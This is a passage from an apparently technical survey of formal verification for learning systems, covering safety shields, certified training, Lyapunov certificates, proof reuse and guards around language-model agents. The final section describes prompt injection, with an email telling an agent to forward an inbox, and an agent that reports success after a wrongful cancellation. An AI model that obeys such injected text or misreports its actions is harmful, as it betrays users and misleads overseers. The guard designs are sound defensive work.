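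Suppose the cart brakes at d = 10 with v = 3. The model predicts v = 2 and d = 8, but the floor is wet and the cart reaches d = 7, still at speed 3. The model monitor detects the mismatch, and the cart can still stop if the brakes grip from now on. If the same thing had happened at d = 3, the cart would have reached d = 0 at speed 3, and even perfect brakes could not have stopped it in time.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) distinguishes bad decisions from mismatches between the model and the physical world. A monitor can discard a bad decision before it reaches the motors, but it can detect a mismatch only after the physical event. To guarantee recovery from a mismatch, the designer has to include conditions such as a wet floor in the model from the start and accept a more cautious shield.

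Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, reduce this cost by letting the shield relax as the agent measures its surroundings. Their example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can count on braking at

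b = (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

and at position x and speed v it must keep x + v²/(2b) ≤ e.

For example, suppose the train's speed is 30 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. If the initial bounds are θ ≥ 0.6 and φ ≤ 0.1, then b = 0.5 and the train must allow 900 metres to stop. If later measurements tighten the bounds to θ ≥ 0.85 and φ ≤ 0.05, then b = 0.8 and about 560 metres is enough. An expert proves the shield safe once, for all values of the bounds, so the train doesn't need a new proof as it learns.

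The measurements are noisy, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also depends on θ and φ staying the same. If ice forms on the rails, bounds from earlier measurements may be wrong.

Other methods learn more of the model from data. For example, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its shield from a learned Markov decision process. Heck and colleagues note that their own guarantee could extend to learned models, but only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. That is difficult because the transitions that matter most are those near an accident, where collecting data is risky. The designer can collect data on the cart's braking far from the wall, but must then assume that the floor is the same near it.

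### Uncertain sensors and real machines

When sensors are uncertain, a strict shield, like the cart's guard, has to block every action that might be unsafe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) proposes a softer response. Its shield multiplies the probability the policy gives to each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a policy would accelerate with probability 0.6 and brake with probability 0.4, and the sensors imply that accelerating is only 20% likely to be safe while braking certainly is. The products are 0.12 and 0.4, so the chance of accelerating falls to

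0.12 / (0.12 + 0.4) ≈ 23%

Because this adjustment is smooth, it works with the usual training methods for neural networks and keeps convergence guarantees that shields lose in deep reinforcement learning if they simply reject actions. But the agent still accelerates almost a quarter of the time, so the policy is safer but still unsafe.

Researchers have applied shields less often than the amount of theory might suggest. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to a lack of convenient software and to the expertise needed to write a formal model of the environment. Their new tool connects shields to standard training code and generates the models automatically for a family of grid worlds. In one grid world, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal fairly well but fell into the lava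 throughout training. With a shield that permitted a small risk, it earned a high reward early and fell in only a few times. In another grid world, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one was still getting caught when training ended.

The tool lists every state explicitly, so it works only for small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer also mention shields for continuous systems and for agents that observe only part of the state. In another approach they describe, a verifier maps where a neural policy is unsafe, and the shield acts only there. This saves effort, but it is safe only if the map covers the whole unsafe region, and the fast mapping methods described earlier miss about a tenth of it.

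According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete settings. Experience with run-time checks on physical robots suggests what problems a shield would face on hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project in which researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm designed to grasp space debris, then attached monitors to check them. The monitors, which reported violations but did not block actions, caught faults that the researchers had introduced on purpose. They also showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation did not suit the physical hardware. A shield computed from that simulation would have contained the same mistakes.

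## Training networks and policies that can be verified

Whether a verifier can prove a property depends on how a network computes its output, and not only on what the output is. The two-ReLU network used earlier,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

never exceeds 0.5, but interval propagation could show only that y ≤ 1, which was too loose for the requirement y ≤ 0.6. Another network gives exactly the same output for every x:

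y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

For x between −1 and 1, the inner ReLU's output lies in [0, 1], so the outer ReLU's input lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and its output in [0, 0.5]. This gives the exact range of y, [0, 0.5], and intervals alone are now enough to prove the requirement. Ordinary training doesn't favor the second network, because both networks make the same predictions and so have the same loss.

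Training a network to resist attacks doesn't solve this. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm searches at each step for the small change to the input that raises the loss most, and the network trains on the changed input. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The network labelled 88.2% of test images correctly, and 73.3% under a strong set of attacks. But a verifier with ten minutes per image could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, though the network may well be robust on most of the others.

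### Training on an upper bound

Suppose a classifier gives label i the score fᵢ, and the correct label is y. The usual loss is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(fᵢ − f_y))

where the sum runs over the wrong labels. Certified training aims instead to reduce the worst loss over the whole input region:

L\* = the maximum of L over every input within ε of the training example

Computing L\* exactly is as hard as verification, so certified training replaces it with an upper bound. Interval or linear bounds give, for each wrong label, a number mᵢ that the margin f_y − fᵢ never falls below anywhere in the region. Then

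L\* ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the right-hand side. When every mᵢ is positive, the calculation also proves that the network is robust on that example.

For instance, take a classifier with two labels and an image on which the margin is 2. Suppose an attack can reduce the margin to 0.5, and intervals show only that it stays above −1. The three losses are

ordinary: log(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.13

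under attack: log(1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.47

upper bound: log(1 + exp(1)) ≈ 1.31

The true worst loss is somewhere between 0.47 and 1.31. Adversarial training reduces the lower figure, and certified training reduces the upper one.

Reducing the upper figure can make the network less accurate. If each input to a neuron may vary by up to ε, interval propagation bounds the change in the neuron's weighted sum by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training on interval bounds therefore favours small weights, even where larger ones would give better predictions.

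### Why looser bounds can train better

Networks trained with intervals, the loosest of the common bounds, have usually done better than networks trained with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst loss. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to how the bounds respond when the weights change.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it needs a loss that changes smoothly with them. CROWN's bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly. For an unstable ReLU with output h and input z between l and u, a common version of CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ 0 when u is smaller than −l, and h ≥ z when u is larger. Suppose l = −1. If u is just below 1, the lower bound on h is 0. If a tiny change in a weight pushes u just above 1, the lower bound drops to −1. Zonotope bounds don't jump in this way, but in the 2021 experiments they were highly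 sensitive to the weights from early in training.

The most successful recent methods mix the two losses:

(1 − w) × (loss under attack) + w × (interval upper bound)

With w = 0.1, the example above gives 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.31 ≈ 0.56. This is no longer an upper bound, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust, and a branch-and-bound verifier has to check the finished network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) varies the weight on the interval term from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As the weight falls, ordinary accuracy rises. The share of images with a proof also rises at first, then drops sharply.

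### What provability costs in accuracy

Researchers report a network's *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right label throughout the region. The table shows some of the best results from 2026. The results from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) come from an automated search over training settings.

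| Images | Change allowed (ε) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 1/255 | 39.8% | 30.7% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | De Palma |

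Large networks trained only for accuracy can label more than 99% of CIFAR-10 correctly, but they differ from these networks in much more than their training, so a fairer comparison keeps the architecture fixed. For changes of 2/255, De Palma found that switching from adversarial to certified training lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.2% to 81.6% and raised the certified share of the first 500 images from 1.2% to 64.4%. For changes of 8/255, ordinary accuracy fell from 78.2% to 55.1%, and the certified share rose from zero to 35.8%. Losing seven points of accuracy may be reasonable for the guarantee at 2/255. At 8/255, the loss is 23 points, and almost two thirds of the images still have no proof.

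Progress has also been uneven. For small changes, newer methods are clearly better than plain interval training, which reaches a certified accuracy of about 56% on CIFAR-10. For changes of 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues got 35.4% from plain interval training, a method from 2018, just by tuning it well. That is almost the same as the 35.5% in the table, although the newer network has higher ordinary accuracy. SortNet, whose design limits how fast its output can change, reaches 40.4% at 8/255 but does little better than plain interval training at 2/255.

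Even these figures are somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings based on results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images instead, the results were almost always worse.

The verifier can also limit certified accuracy. A wider network in the benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe had an ordinary accuracy of 85.4% but a certified accuracy of only 60.3% at 2/255. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds without a result on another 14.3% of the images, so the network could be robust on up to 74.6%.

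### Train, verify, add the failures

Certified training covers small regions around training examples. A controller's safety or stability usually depends on conditions that must hold at every point of a large region. For these, researchers use counterexample-guided training:

1. Train the network on sample states.
2. Run a verifier over the whole region.
3. If it finds counterexamples, add them to the training data and return to step 1.
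4. If it proves that none exist, stop.

In the earlier run that crashed the cart, the network accelerated at d = 3 with v = 2. Training on that failure might correct the network there but leave it accelerating at d = 5 with v = 2, where the cart would need 6 units to stop. Finding this second failure would take another round, so returning many counterexamples at once saves rounds.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, apply this loop to Lyapunov functions, training a network V to be positive away from the target state and to decrease as the system moves. One of their test systems is

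ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂

ẋ₂ = −x₂

It settles at (0, 0), but no polynomial can serve as its Lyapunov function over the whole plane.

V is a ReLU network, so it divides the region into pieces on which it is linear. On each piece, V takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that it is positive. The slopes of V are also constant there. If they are a and b, the decrease condition becomes

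a(−x₁ + x₁x₂) − bx₂ < 0

The network now appears in the condition only as two fixed numbers, which makes the condition much easier to check. Branch and bound checks it using the exact equations of motion. One early candidate with eight neurons divided the square from −10 to 10 into 16 pieces. The verifier found violations in ten of them and returned a counterexample from each.

A network with two layers of eight neurons satisfied the conditions over that square, with 73 pieces and a reported time of 8.3 seconds. Widening the range of x₁ to ±100 raised the number of pieces to 246 and the time to 19 seconds. The hardest system was a neural-controlled robot arm with two joints, whose angles and speeds could each vary by up to π/8 from the target. It took 53 minutes, and none of the three other tools succeeded. An epidemic model with nine state variables took only 17 seconds, so difficulty doesn't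 depend only on the number of variables.

A system that starts near the edge of such a box could still leave it before settling, so the guarantee covers only a set inside the box that the system cannot leave.

The controller can be trained in the same loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that starting with counterexamples alone works poorly, because when the controller barely works, failures accumulate faster than training can remove them. Their first stage therefore trains on a mixture of states inside and outside the current estimate of the stable region, and expands the training area as the controller improves. For a cart balancing a pole, the stable region filled less than 1% of the final training area, so random sampling would rarely have found it.

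The second stage removes the remaining counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN then attempts the proof. The resulting stable regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Verification was 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, an SMT solver for non-linear formulas. The proof excludes a small area around the target, where V isn't exactly zero and small violations are unavoidable.

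Such a loop ends in a proof only if the last check was complete. In *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), for example, the counterexample stage stops once fewer than 1% of the samples violate the condition and the store of counterexamples has stopped growing. That is a sensible point to stop training, but violations may remain. If a loop never ends, the designer doesn't learn why. The system may be unstable, or the network may be too small to represent a valid certificate.

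The same method works for barrier functions. Vertovec and colleagues point out that a larger network can certify a larger safe region but is harder to verify.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

Another approach is to train a network in the usual way and then copy its behaviour into something simpler. A decision tree chooses an action by asking a series of questions about the state. This one controls the cart:

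- If v is 2 or more, brake.
- If v is 0 or 1 and d is 3 or more, accelerate.
- If v is 0 or 1 and d is less than 3, brake.

Braking always preserves the cart's invariant, so only the second rule needs checking. That rule leads to a speed of at most 2, from which the cart needs at most 3 units in total to stop. Since d is at least 3, the second rule also preserves the invariant, and the tree is safe for unlimited time.

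But it is slow. Starting at rest 10 units from the wall, it arrives in 7 seconds, compared with 6 for the fastest safe policy. From 100 units away, it takes 67 seconds instead of 19, because it never exceeds a speed of 2. More branches would allow higher speeds but would also add cases to prove.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for learning such trees from a network. The tree's mistakes lead to states the network never reached, so copying the network's choices in the states it normally visits isn't enough. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records the states it reaches and the action the network would take in each, and fits a new tree to all the data so far. It repeats this and keeps the best tree.

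A small tree can't copy every decision, so VIPER gives each state a weight:

(value of the best action) − (value of the worst action)

using the network's own estimates of future reward. For the cart, a state one step from an unavoidable crash gets a large weight. A state far from the wall at low speed gets a small one, since a poor choice there loses only a little time.

Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, another keeps a pole balanced on a cart, and a third, which plays a variant of the Atari game Pong, is robust to small changes in its input. Each tree performed as well as the network it came from, but the inputs were a few meaningful numbers, such as the position of the ball. A tree that tested individual pixels would need far more branches.

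### Alternating between a network and a program

VIPER verifies the tree after learning has finished, so it does nothing to prevent accidents during training. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, address this with a system called Revel. It keeps a simple symbolic policy, which has a proof of safety, alongside a neural network. At each step, Revel uses the network's action if that action keeps the system within the proved invariant, and the symbolic policy's action otherwise. Learning then alternates between two phases:

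1. Improve the network by ordinary training, with the symbolic policy as a safeguard.
2. Fit a new symbolic policy to the combined behaviour, and prove that it is safe.

The new symbolic policy becomes the safeguard for the next round. Revel's safeguard can become less restrictive as the agent learns, whereas a fixed one, like the shields described earlier, can permanently block good actions. Revel never has to verify the network, which would be too slow to do repeatedly during training.

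On simulated control tasks, Revel explored safely in many cases where constrained policy optimization, a method that only discourages violations, did not. It could also find better policies than earlier methods with safety proofs. The second phase can still lose some performance, because a simple program can't copy everything the network does.

### Policies written by language models

A language model can write a readable policy directly, without a neural policy to copy. Verification doesn't depend on the author being trustworthy, so the proof for the cart's three rules would be the same if a language model had written them.

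*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration, mainly for driving tasks. A language model receives a task in ordinary English and describes the steps for carrying it out. Software converts the steps into a finite automaton, and a model checker tests the automaton against separately written requirements. The number of requirements each automaton satisfies is then used as feedback to train the language model further. This training raised the share of requirements satisfied from 60% to 90%.

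The remaining 10% matters less than it would for a neural policy, because the model checker identifies each failure before anyone uses the controller, so the designer can reject that controller and ask for another. The coding agent mentioned earlier that writes policies for game characters selects them by their reward in the game, which doesn't guarantee that failures are found before use. But a model checker can't detect violations of a requirement that was never specified.

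## What can be proved about learning and later updates

A proof about a trained policy is made after training and stops applying when training resumes. Someone who plans to let an agent learn while in use also needs to know whether learning will produce a policy that meets the requirement, and whether the policy will still meet it after the next update.

### How much experience a guarantee needs

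Before the learner sees any data, a typical probably approximately correct (PAC) bound in reinforcement learning guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected total reward will be within ε of the best possible, whatever state it starts from. δ allows for unlucky data and ε for small errors.

Take a Markov decision process with S states and A actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and discount factor γ. Suppose the learner has a simulator that it can set to any state to try any action. The best algorithms then need roughly

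N ≈ S·A·ln(S·A/δ) / ((1 − γ)³·ε²)

simulated steps, up to a constant factor, and in the worst case no algorithm can do much better. The factor S·A is there because the learner has to try every action in every state. The ε² arises because halving the error of an average takes four times as much data. The term 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and errors add up over those steps.

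The cart with a top speed of 5 and at most 10 units to the wall has 66 states and three actions, so S·A = 198. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total reward is 10. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05,

N ≈ 198 × ln(3,960) × 1,000 / 0.01 ≈ 164 million

A real cart making one decision per second would need about five years, though a fast simulator could finish in minutes. An agent with three actions and a state made up of ten quantities, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰ states, and N is about 8 × 10¹⁶. A simulator running a million steps per second would need about 2,600 years.

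Even when the learner has enough data, the bound concerns reward, not safety. Suppose an agent earns 1 every second until it crashes, so the best possible total is 10. A policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing each second earns

1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 9.91

which is within 0.1 of the best. Over an hour, that policy crashes with probability 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

The assumptions are also hard to meet. If the simulator is inaccurate, the bound holds only for the simulated world. Without a simulator, the agent has to reach each state by itself and try unfamiliar actions there, including dangerous ones unless a shield blocks them. The agent must also observe the full state, and the world's probabilities must never change. The formula treats every state separately, so the bound does not cover neural networks, which can learn from far less data because they apply what they learn in one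 state to similar ones.

### Testing a policy before using it

Another option is to let the agent learn in any way it likes and attach the guarantee to a test at the end. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed this idea in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019), under the name Seldonian algorithms. The user supplies a measurable requirement and a permitted error probability δ. A typical algorithm then works as follows:

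1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to compute a bound on how badly the candidate could violate the requirement. The bound must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. If the bound meets the requirement, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The probability of returning a candidate that violates the requirement is then at most δ. This guarantee is possible because the algorithm is allowed to return no candidate.

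In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of about 43,000 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. They required the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with 95% confidence. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference within the limit, but with too little data they often returned no solution.

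Testing an agent's policy this way is harder, because the available data usually come from an older policy. The test can correct for this by giving each recorded run the weight

(probability of its actions under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the 20 actions in a run, that run's weight is 2²⁰, or about a million. A few runs can then determine the whole estimate, and the bound becomes too loose to approve any new policy. The method works best when runs are short or the new policy stays close to the old one.

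The designer must also avoid testing one candidate after another until one passes. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

### How many runs without a failure are enough

The simplest test is to run the policy many times and look for failures. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is below p, we need

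(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms gives

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

At 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, which gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a failure probability of one in a thousand. Ruling out one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs. If each run is an hour of driving, that would take a single car about 340,000 years. A single failure raises the number of runs needed by almost 60%.

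Test runs can easily fail to be independent. Suppose a tester drives 100 times in each of 30 kinds of weather, and whether the car fails depends only on the weather. The 3,000 runs then provide only as much evidence as 30 independent runs, which is enough to rule out a failure probability of about 10%, but not 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs come from the same mix of conditions that the agent will meet in use, and that the policy stays the same. An agent that learns between runs has a new policy each time, so its earlier successes are weak evidence about what it will do next, and strictly, the count of successes should restart from zero after every update.

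### Agents that edit their own plans

NASA engineers faced this problem early because they wanted spacecraft that could adapt far from Earth. *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems* (Pecheur, Visser and Simmons, 2001) lists three options that participants discussed for systems that learn after deployment: verify again continually, prove that learning cannot leave the safe region, or certify a whole class of systems at once. A partial program that is safe under every completion is an example of the third option. The participants agreed that the problem was very hard and that they did not know what to require. For instance, it was unclear whether a system that might be briefly unsafe while adapting to broken hardware should count as having failed.

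Gordon's agents, which edit their own finite-state plans, already combined continual re-verification with proofs that certain edits are safe. Her running example has three agents on another planet. A far rover collects samples and passes them to an intermediate rover, which delivers them to a lander, which transmits data to Earth. Two of the requirements are:

- The intermediate rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting.
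- Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

A model checker confirmed that the combined plan meets both.

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander adapts by deleting "transmit" from its plan. Gordon proved that the new plan doesn't need to be rechecked. Deleting an action only removes possible runs, so every remaining run was already possible under the old plan, which met both requirements. The same argument covers any requirement that every run must satisfy. But Gordon points out that an edit could remove every run, leaving a plan that meets the requirements only because it can't do anything.

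Other edits are less safe:

| Edit to a single plan | "This never happens" | "Every trigger gets a response" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Redirect an action to the current state, or to one already a single step away | Preserved | Can fail |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Can fail | Can fail |

Redirecting an action can't make a forbidden action possible, because it gives the agent no new actions. But it can create an endless loop. Suppose action *a* leads to a state from which the agent must eventually do *d*, and the requirement is that *d* always follows *a*. If learning redirects *a* back to the state where the agent takes it, the agent can repeat *a* forever and never do *d*.

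When several agents each edit their own plans, only deleting and narrowing remain safe without a recheck. For example, a redirection that looks harmless in the lander's plan can put all three agents into a combination of states they could not reach before.

For the remaining edits, Gordon's partial recheck starts from the states where the edited transition begins and explores only what can follow. When an edit just widens a condition, a quicker test can replace this search. For a "never" requirement, the test checks only that the newly allowed action isn't forbidden. For a response requirement, it checks that the new action isn't a trigger and doesn't take the place of a needed response.

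She timed these methods on random plans for three agents with 45 states each, which gives 91,125 joint states:

| Edit | Requirement | Recheck from scratch | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change any one transition | Response | 0.77 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Widen a condition | Never | 0.21 seconds | 0.000002 seconds |
| Widen a condition | Response | 2,871 seconds | 0.000006 seconds |

The half-billion-fold speed-up comes from the last row, but the two methods compared there produce different results. The full check listed every violation it could find, more than 12,000 on average, and each one triggered another search. The quick test only accepts or rejects an edit, and half of its verdicts were false alarms. An incremental search that also listed the violations took 2,424 seconds, hardly less than starting from scratch. False alarms matter little if the agent has other edits to try,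 because it can test millions of them in the time one full check takes.

Gordon left the repair of a failed plan to future work. A 2019 report from the Air Force Research Laboratory describes an automated framework for checking a system's plan to repair itself. The framework rechecks the critical properties that the plan affects and measures the risk of violating them.

Gordon, by then named Spears, later became less optimistic about formal methods. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*, she said that she had always found them difficult to scale to complex real-world problems and now leaned towards checking at run time. Researchers at NASA Ames who followed up her work had also turned to run-time checking, comparing an adaptive controller's behaviour with a reference model.

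### Reusing a proof after retraining a network

Retraining a neural network usually changes almost every weight a little, so there is no unchanged part that a verifier can skip rechecking. But the old proof may still show how to construct a new one.

The two-ReLU network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) meets the requirement y ≤ 0.6 for x between −1 and 1, and the proof splits the problem on the sign of x. Suppose retraining changes the network to

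y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.55)

The verifier can try the same split first. If x < 0, both ReLUs give zero. If x ≥ 0, the first gives x and the second gives at least x − 0.55, so y ≤ 0.55. The requirement still holds, and the verifier didn't have to search for a useful split. If retraining had changed 0.5 to 0.65, the same steps would give only y ≤ 0.65, and the network does reach 0.65 at x = 1. The old split may therefore still help after retraining, but the verifier must recompute every bound.

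Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues applied this idea to branch and bound in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). Their tool, IVAN, saves the tree of splits from the original proof, drops the splits that helped little, and starts from the rest when the network changes. On average it was 2.4 times faster than verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for the ACAS Xu networks, which are useful savings but far smaller than Gordon's.

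Another method bounds the difference between the old and new outputs. In the example, the new output exceeds the old one by at most 0.05. The old output never exceeded 0.5, so the new one never exceeds 0.55. This works only if the old network met its requirement by at least that bound. The margin can be small. In Pulina and Tacchella's robot-arm network, adding one training example was sometimes enough to invalidate a proof.

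### Proving that learning code is correct

All these guarantees assume that the learning program does what its designer intended. A mistake in the program can be hard to notice. For example, if a programmer leaves the discount factor out of the Q-learning update, the program still runs and the agent still learns something, but its estimates are wrong.

Training a network depends on computing gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each weight. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017), Selsam, Liang and Dill describe Certigrad, a system they wrote in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. They proved that Certigrad's randomly sampled gradients are correct on average, and used it to train an image model about as well as TensorFlow, a standard tool, could. The proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact and assumes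 that an outside library does the matrix arithmetic correctly.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system for defining, training and verifying networks inside Lean, covers much more of modern practice. George, Cruden and colleagues proved that backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing gradients, gives the true derivative for the networks TorchLean supports, provided each operation's own derivative is right. (A theorem like this has to exclude the point zero for ReLU, which has no derivative there.) Training and verification use the same description of the network. Ordinarily, a designer exports the network to a separate verifier, which may handle details such as padding the edges of an image differently. The proof would then be about a slightly different network from the one in use. TorchLean's proofs do not cover the fast GPU routines.

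*Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) presents a tool that computes derivatives and proves each one correct. Given log(3/x), it returns a derivative equal to −1/x, the condition x ≠ 0 under which the derivative is valid, and a proof that Lean checks. The tool handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. However, it accepts only functions of one variable, while a network's loss depends on thousands or billions of weights.

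Other proofs concern the algorithm itself. *CertRL* (2020) proves in Coq (now called Rocq) that value iteration and policy iteration converge to the best policy of a certain kind. Both methods compute a policy from a known Markov decision process, so they don't learn from experience. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges when its data come from a single continuing run. Such proofs are worth checking by machine because published ones have contained serious errors. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper in which a major result was entirely wrong, according to the paper's own erratum.

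The theorem covers finite problems in which the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns about the best one. That policy must keep returning to every state and action, and the learning rate at step t must be

1 / (t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1

With ν = 0.8, the rate after a million steps is about 0.000016. Like the convergence theorem for partial programs, this one gives no limit on how long learning may take. It also doesn't cover agents that change their behaviour as they learn, as most do in practice, and Zhang expects that covering them will need major changes to the proof. The theorem is about the mathematical update rule, so a program written to implement the rule could still contain a bug.

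Writing such proofs is getting easier. Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean and finished in three months of part-time work with help from language models. In November 2025, Zhang judged that the models could not have done it alone. By August 2026, an automated research system called AutoOPT had produced a machine-checked convergence theory for an optimisation method in 7,384 lines of Lean (*A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, 2026).

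However, a learning program can be entirely correct and still learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose the cart's reward is its speed, a crash simply ends the run, and γ = 0.9. From d = 6 with v = 3, the best the cart can do without crashing is to move at speeds 3, 2 and 1, which earns

3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61

If it coasts to the wall and then accelerates through it, it earns

3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 4 = 8.94

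Q-learning code without a single bug, given enough experience, would therefore learn to drive the cart through the wall.

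## Checking the code around a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. The model is far too large for the verifiers described earlier, but it acts on the world only through ordinary code, which people can verify.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe the usual arrangement as a loop. In the notation of the taxi program, it looks roughly like this:

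```
(defun run-agent (request)
  (let ((seen (list request)))
    (loop repeat max-steps
      do (let ((step (choose (all-texts))))   ; CHOICE POINT: what to write next?
           (if (tool-call? step)
               (push (execute step) seen)
               (return step))))))
```

The code fixes which tools exist, how many steps the agent may take and when the run ends. The model fills in the rest, using what it has seen so far. The loop is therefore a partial program with one choice point, and a designer can add a guard by replacing "(execute step)" with

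(if (permitted step) (execute step) (refuse step))

As with the cart, whatever the guard enforces holds for every completion, so nobody has to examine the model.

Some programs fix more of the order of the agent's steps. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) presents Aria, in which a coding agent writes proofs about software. The program takes one theorem at a time, prompts the model for a proof and runs a proof checker. If the checker rejects the proof, the program sends back the error and prompts the model again, up to thirty times. The program accepts only proofs that have passed the checker.

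The comparison with a partial program has limits. The taxi chose among four directions, whereas a model can write any text. A guard can check an email's address against a list, but it has no list of acceptable messages. The model can also write a script and run it, so one permitted step may contain a program that the designer never saw. Some of the text the model reads comes from strangers. An agent that summarises a user's emails may read one that tells it to forward the inbox to someone else, and may follow that instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The convergence theorems for partial programs don't apply, because the model is usually trained beforehand and the loop doesn't adjust it.

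### From a rule to an enforced action

Without a guard, a typical tool carries out any well-formed call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that cancels a non-refundable reservation. The cancellation goes through without an error, and the agent may report success.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for writing guards. One of their rules covers bank transfers:

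```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob:

1. The model proposes a call to the transfer tool.
2. AgentSpec intercepts the call before it runs, because it matches the trigger.
3. AgentSpec runs "is_to_family_member", an ordinary function, on the call.
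4. If the answer is no, AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user. The transfer goes ahead only if the user approves.

The rule guarantees that no money goes to anyone outside the family without approval, provided that every transfer uses this tool and the function recognises family members correctly. If the function compared only first names, a transfer to a new colleague called Bob would go through without approval when a family member is also called Bob.

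Wang and colleagues also wrote rules for a household robot, such as one that stops it from pouring water on a laptop. The rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, and the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took milliseconds. However, the researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test. Rules that a language model wrote from examples caught about 71% of the hazards.

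### Permissions that can only shrink

AgentSpec allows any action that no rule mentions, whereas Progent, by Shi and colleagues, blocks such actions. In Progent, a language model writes a list of permitted calls from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. If the request is to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, the first list permits only a search for that email.

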